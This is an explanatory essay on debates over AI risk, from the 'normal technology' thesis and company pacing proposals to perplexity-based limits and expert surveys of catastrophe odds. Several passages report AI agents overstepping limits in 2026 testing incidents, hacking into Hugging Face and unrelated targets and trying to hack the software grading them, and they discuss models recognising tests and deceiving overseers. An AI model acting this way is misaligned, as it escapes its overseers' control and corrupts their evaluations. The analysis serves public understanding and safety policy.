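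Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that high test scores show AI is ready for professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling legal knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and there is no single right answer to mark it against. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work.

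One objection is that people have adopted AI unusually fast. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. The comparison with electricity is weak here because a sufficiently good AI agent, unlike a dynamo, might do much of the work of adapting a business to use it. The agent would still need permission, access to unwritten knowledge and somebody to accept liability for its mistakes, so this would probably shorten the delay but not remove it.

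### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They deny that people must therefore lose control of it, because they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but far more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge, and that AI is another such tool.

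In this view, a catastrophe requires a capable system to first acquire great power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen and try to prevent the second by giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from acquiring that power, using methods from engineering and computer security. These include giving a system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a preset limit.

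This works only if people decide how much power a system has. An agent that can find an unknown flaw in a network may gain access that nobody gave it, in which case its capability has directly given it power. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often that will happen.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system this literal-minded would fail much earlier. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, its makers would soon withdraw it for repairs, and no company would put it in charge of anything important. A system that behaves well until it has power is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.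 But their argument relies on early tests to weed out bad systems, and those tests are less reassuring because there is evidence that some models can recognise them.

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurement settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects to setting such risks aside, and the comparison partly supports that objection, since a 2% chance was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research, but they object to drastic restrictions while the answer is unknown.

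### Defences outside the model

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is marketing or the start of a fraud. Training the model to refuse would block honest users, and a criminal could split the work into innocent-looking requests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would rely on screening and on controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment.

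They call the general strategy resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. It includes funding research on risks, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report harmful incidents and helping defenders use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think the knowledge needed to build such AI has already spread too widely for these limits to work, and that a market with only a few models would expose everyone to the same flaws. People who fear a catastrophe also worry about shared flaws, but many favour tighter control.

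Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the two policies conflict. Encouraging competition and open models would spread power if AI is a normal technology, but would make AI harder to contain if it becomes superintelligent. They recommend encouraging both cautiously and being ready to change course.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not of safety. In their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection against misuse. Protection depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, and on what governments do to help the defenders.

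Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Earlier attempts to restrict software also went badly. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit encryption and investigated a programmer for releasing it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Schools, hospitals and power grids still lack defences. A few months may matter a lot to a hospital that has not started on them, so the case against restrictions is weaker while these defences are mostly still to be built.

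### The argument from company choices

In March 2023 an open letter asked for a pause in AI training. Four AI ethics scholars, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a response that month. They had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. They replied that AI is already causing harm, and that this harm comes from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

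On this view, somebody is responsible for each harm. People decide to train models on writers' and artists' work without asking them, set the pay of the workers who clean the data, and judge that a product is good enough to sell. Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. These harms do not require an AI system with goals of its own, and a model that followed instructions perfectly would not prevent them.

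The same scholars think a few powerful people choose the words everyone else uses to discuss AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College and calls it a marketing term from the start. It now covers protein prediction, chess, translation and software that can supposedly identify criminals from their faces. Bender thinks grouping them together is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests a single technology that can do everything. This is a fair warning about face-reading software, since progress in protein prediction doesn't make it more credible. The warning applies less to general-purpose models, because one model can translate, write code and summarise a contract.

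Donald Trump gave a newer example in September 2026, when he urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that such language misdirects public concern and distorts the law, whether the speaker is promising utopia or warning of machines that escape.

Company leaders do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but that can't explain every warning. Hinton, Bengio and many others who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence were asking for something that would hurt the companies. The argument from corporate power is a good reason to ask who benefits from a claim, but a self-interested warning may still be true.

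### Where the two camps differ

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread, and they see slow adoption as an obstacle to its benefits. They ask governments to help with training, open data and clearer liability rules, and to tax AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Some critics reject the technology, or at least its description as "normal". Audrey Watters, who writes about education, gave a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* in November 2026.

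Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from the ethics scholars over profit. They expect many unsafe products to fail in the market and want regulation to fill the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and now leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. The ethics scholars see the pursuit of profit as a main source of the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of social media supports that view. When a car crashes, everyone can see who made it, but it is very hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm damaged somebody's life, so neither customers nor regulators have corrected the social media companies. Harm from software that rejects job applicants or benefit claims seems similarly hard to prove.

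A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage, so someone could accept all of it and still not know which of those laws to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor do take present harms seriously. They write that if AI is normal, then discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks, and they blame "the current path of capitalism" for such harms.

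### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many in both groups suspect that dramatic warnings crowd out all other concerns. Sinha complained in September 2026 that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public and political discussion that month, and that this had happened at least once a year since the 2023 pause letter. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, Klonick (2026) argued that self-serving hype about the summer's testing incidents was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

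The claim could mean that the public stops caring about present harms, or that governments and journalists neglect them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first meaning in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

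The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned participants much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. The sample was large, so the experiments are unlikely to have missed a big effect, but they are weak evidence about what years of such headlines would do. Hoes and Gilardi also published before the incidents of 2026 made the catastrophic stories more vivid.

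The experiments do not test the second meaning. Survey respondents can be very worried about every risk, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which risks to discuss. To test for that effect, researchers would have to compare committee time, news coverage, research grants or enforcement budgets before and after a wave of warnings. The available signs are mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor counted about 700 AI-related bills considered by American state legislatures in 2024, the year after the pause letter. European law now covers both fundamental rights and loss of control. Neither fact rules out distraction, because nobody knows what lawmakers would have done without the warnings.

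### The forecasts after 2026

The economic forecast has done fairly well so far. In May 2026 Thompson found average economic growth in the United States, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Growth has since picked up, to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were spending heavily on AI. Yet output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Heavy investment with little gain in productivity is consistent with the history of electricity. But the forecast covers decades, and 20 months is too short a time to confirm it.

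In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) offered unreliability as a reason for the delay. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which makes it useful for those tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. In the original 2025 essay, he and Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in the talk he said that translators' employment had stayed roughly stable.

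Narayanan's doubts about creativity held up less well. He told the conference that language models seemed nowhere close to the great scientific advances that come from connecting two unrelated fields, and he quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in support. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and with it two other central conjectures in analysis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, again with AI. That month Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how quickly AI was progressing in mathematics.

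Narayanan could partly defend his view, because he had already said that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can check a proof. The 2025 essay also allowed for sudden advances in AI methods. But it predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Chess was already one, and research mathematics now looks like a strong candidate to be another. The essay's most specific predictions were that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Progress in mathematics is little evidence about either prediction, and the essay did not specify how large a margin would count as meaningful.

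The testing incidents were a bigger problem for this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in September that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be and therefore how fast it might improve at hacking. The last admission bears on the distinction between capability and power, because the agents used their hacking skills to get access that nobody had meant to give them.

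Kapoor and Narayanan still think the framework holds. Known control methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so they see the attack mainly as a security failure. They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at concealing it and far from causing serious harm. This is a reasonable reading of 2026, but better agents may conceal their behaviour better. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that control is not a solved problem. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and would put extra money into control before alignment.

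Some critics think it was a mistake to compare AI to past technologies. *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That is a fair point, because slow adoption is evidence about employers and hospitals and doesn't show what a very capable agent would do inside a computer network.

The scholars who blame company choices can explain the incidents more easily. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a *New York Times* report that two employees had told OpenAI's executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, and they added no security measures. If that is right, a commercial deadline helped cause the best-known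 case of AI agents escaping their limits. The case also makes it hard to separate present harms from catastrophic ones, because the same kind of decision could cause either.

McKee (2026) builds on this idea in *Who Can Say No?*, arguing that organisations give away control one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to refuse. McKee proposes a named person for every consequential decision, a supervisor with the authority to stop the work, and published figures comparing the time a company takes to build a system with the time it takes to check it. McKee looked at fifty older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

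## The companies' view that AI is dangerous but worth building

The leaders of the biggest AI companies share many of the fears of catastrophe but keep building AI. In an investor prospectus that leaked in September 2026, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company also warned investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Company leaders have a reason for building it despite the danger, but their critics find that reason too convenient.

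### The case for building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest explanation of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the benefits, a long delay would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

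Amodei also thinks the technology will arrive even if one company refuses to build it. He wrote that not building it might mean that one "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the present period a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". A company that believes this thinks it can't prevent powerful AI but may still influence how it arrives.

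In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed. Developers can lower it by training models carefully, examining what happens inside them, adding safeguards and holding a model back when something looks wrong. Other companies may then copy these practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Hiring is one way this happens. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

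OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, make a similar case in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. They call human empowerment and control "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. They are more positive about competition than Amodei, who fears that it can push companies into a race to the bottom. Altman and Brockman say competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps stop power from concentrating in a few hands.

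### Does a careful leader help?

The Race to the Top reduces risk only if the good Anthropic does by setting an example for other companies outweighs the harm it does by spurring them on. Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody can properly test whether the strategy has reduced risk, because that would mean comparing today's industry with one in which Anthropic never existed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their company as the more responsible one, and it is now among OpenAI's strongest competitors.

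Any company can make the same argument about itself. If each laboratory believes it is more careful than its rivals, each has a reason to stay ahead, and together they create the race they all complain about. Beliefs about China can have the same effect.

The claim about rivals is partly true. If open-weight models are only months behind, as Kapoor and Narayanan think, a company that stopped alone would give the world little extra time. But this is also a reason to stop or slow down together. It supports racing only if agreement is impossible, and until September 2026 the companies had made little visible effort to find out whether it was.

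### The call to slow down

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September brought the argument to a mass audience. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon accepted that the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was real but thought it was not enough to withstand the pressure on the companies. He said researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

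In Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an interview for the news site Axios, Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused both companies. His language about Anthropic was stronger than his evidence, since he had worked there for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

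According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

This partly continued earlier positions. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in June Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development, and in July Altman had said developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Amodei had also signed a July petition in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace automated AI development. akrolsmir's copy of the petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signatories by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous.

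Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he described as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software grading its performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

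Amodei offered no calculation for the date in his forecast. The incident shows the kind of behaviour he fears, but it is much weaker evidence that agents will be able to keep control of hijacked computers while thousands of security engineers try to remove them.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
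- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says that studying those models to solve today's problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks current models give researchers plenty to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

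Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, but missiles are easy to define and count, and nobody had agreed on a unit for AI progress.

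### Support and opposition

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and later said on X that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres.

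ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown and that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety alone. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic.

Donald Trump opposed the idea on 13 September. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", and said the United States had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". He did not rule out guardrails. On 29 September he brought the companies to the White House to sign an accord he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all accepted it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement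 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord is one page long and leaves room for future laws. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord endorsed something like the first step of Amodei's plan. The third step, international coordination, met more resistance. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal, although the White House had just set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By 20 November, Trump had softened his position somewhat and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping.

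### Assessors inside the companies

The first step of the plan is the furthest along. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

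Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, thinks the comparison fails. He points out that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that the threat of heavy fines gives them power. He says assessors who sit beside Anthropic's engineers, with similar skills but a fraction of the pay, will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

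The published terms address part of this concern. An assessor who can publish a critical report over a company's objections does more than improve the company's image, and METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic's incidents shows that such access can produce outside scrutiny. But neither agreement, as announced, gives an assessor the power to stop a release. Amodei asked governments from the beginning to make the arrangement compulsory for his competitors, and his November essay includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could remove the weakness that worries Karpf most, which is that a company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

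### The lawsuit

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

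The suit relies on the leaders' warnings as sincere admissions, whereas Amodei presents his as part of behaving responsibly. Whatever the court decides, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage frank statements about risk, so if executives give fewer warnings in future, they may still be just as worried.

### Choosing a measure for the limit

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a unit for AI progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, identifies it as perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is another way of expressing the pretraining error, −log p:

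perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of 0.9, perplexity falls to about 1.1, which is better. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that no laboratory cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

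*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman built on this on 30 November by proposing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would evolve, which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called a fancy way of saying there are none. That criticism is close to the truth if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if the safeguards are demanding and somebody else judges them.

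Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own curve and named three drawbacks. The main one is that perplexity covers only pretraining and misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and software rewards success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

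The second drawback Kaplan sees is that a company could change its training so that the measured error looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

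An independent estimate supports his main objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts whether the result transfers, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages. Still, halving the speed would be a large effect, and Amodei has asked for something short of a stop.

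### Has anyone slowed down?

AI companies have not obviously slowed their model releases since September. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and on 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Neon behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In August OpenAI had said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns.

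None of this strictly breaks a promise. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast", some of these models were probably well advanced before his essay, and nobody knows how many there would have been without it. But outsiders will find it almost impossible to check whether a company has kept a promise to go slower than it might have. The curves OpenAI and Anthropic have now published may help, because a real slowdown in pretraining should eventually flatten them. By Kaplan's argument, though, a flatter curve could also mean that a company had moved its effort into reinforcement learning.

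### Belief, marketing or favourable rules

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts business ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on 19 November, in a sale worth about $81 billion. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Postponing a public sale is therefore not much evidence that a company is slowing down.

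Some people read the warnings as marketing, and Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence against this reading, since companies routinely list risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe is better evidence, because it does little to promote the company. The 267 anonymous signatures on the July petition are also better evidence, because the signers could not gain publicity from them.

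The suspicion that companies want favourable rules is harder to dismiss. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the law to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also urged the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Altman and Musk had little reason to support rules written for Anthropic alone, but rules that are expensive to follow can suit every established company. However, Heck also asked for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models, which could hurt Anthropic.

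A company can believe its warnings and also profit from them, so its actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements, especially when those actions hurt its business. OpenAI put itself at some disadvantage by publishing its perplexity figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of its position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting "a real cost to itself". Holding back a finished model while rivals released theirs, or letting outside assessors block a release, would hurt a company far more. A company that was only marketing would do neither, and one that mainly wanted favourable rules would accept limits that hurt its rivals more than itself.

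A company's refusal to slow down unilaterally would not prove it was insincere, because under the theory behind the Race to the Top, careful developers should stay in front. That justification no longer applies when a limit binds everyone. Amodei's November principles include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so a bill that applied them to every leading company would be a good test of Anthropic's sincerity. Anthropic would have to decide whether to support the bill even if its next model would be the first to exceed the limit.

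## How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at an AI company, has estimated a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. Several organisations have put similar questions to larger groups, and the typical answer has ranged from under 1% to 25%. Much of that variation comes from differences in who they asked and which outcome they asked about.

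### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It paid people to take part, and 2,778 did, a response rate of around 15%. The group randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction to see whether the wording mattered (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

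The most common version of the question asked how likely people thought it was that "future AI advances" would end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" for humanity. Another version asked about the same outcome if it were caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, but with a 100-year limit. In the table, the median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is the average.

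| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

Respondents disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the answers to the first version and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

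Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about how good or bad the long-run effect would be, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance they gave to an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

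In the table, respondents gave extinction from losing control of AI a higher median and mean probability than extinction from AI in general, which is inconsistent because the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered the two versions of the question, but the means of two random groups this large would rarely differ by three percentage points by chance. The version that named a mechanism probably got higher estimates because it made extinction easier to imagine.

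The outcome respondents were asked about is also broader than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% represents everyone dying and how much represents humanity surviving without power over its future. Several respondents wrote in disasters other than extinction, which is some evidence that extinction's share is small. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of extinction therefore distorts it.

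These figures are now dated. They hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though ChatGPT was released in between and respondents moved their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task 13 years closer, to 2047. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the results were not yet out when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025, and the AI Impacts blog listed none in January 2026. Kauk was still using the 2023 data that November.

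### Why a median of 5% does not mean 5% of researchers

News reports have sometimes turned the median into a claim that 5% of AI researchers expect human extinction. Ten invented answers are enough to show the mistake:

0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. Both happen to match the first row of the table. Only one of the ten people (10%), the one who answered 70%, thinks the outcome is more likely than not.

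If that person had answered 20% instead, nobody would expect the outcome, but the median would still be 5%. The same would be true of the median if the four highest answers were all 100%. The median measures how worried the typical respondent is and gives almost no information about how many are very worried. Their answers do raise the mean, which is why it is about three times the median here.

Kauk's figures give a rough lower limit on how many real respondents expected the outcome. If the middle 90% of answers stopped at 70%, about one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more. At least that many must have put the chance above 50%, so the press version may even be too low.

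Chatbots can make opinion look more settled than it is. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the first version of the question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so they were probably repeating what people had written. Counting a chatbot's estimate as a separate opinion therefore partly counts the same surveys twice.

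### Specialists against superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but most have no particular skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, compared specialists with superforecasters, who have a strong measured record of accurate forecasts but usually don't specialise in the subject. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded the 169 participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

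The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These figures cover only extinction, whereas the AI Impacts question also included "similar disempowerment". Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Superforecasters gave a higher probability, 2.13%, to a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe of that size, at 4%, but that AI was about ten times more likely than nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

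One possible reason for the gap is the specialists' ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. About 42% of them had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement may have shaped their estimates, or people who already feared AI may have been drawn to it. The attendance figures are consistent with both explanations.

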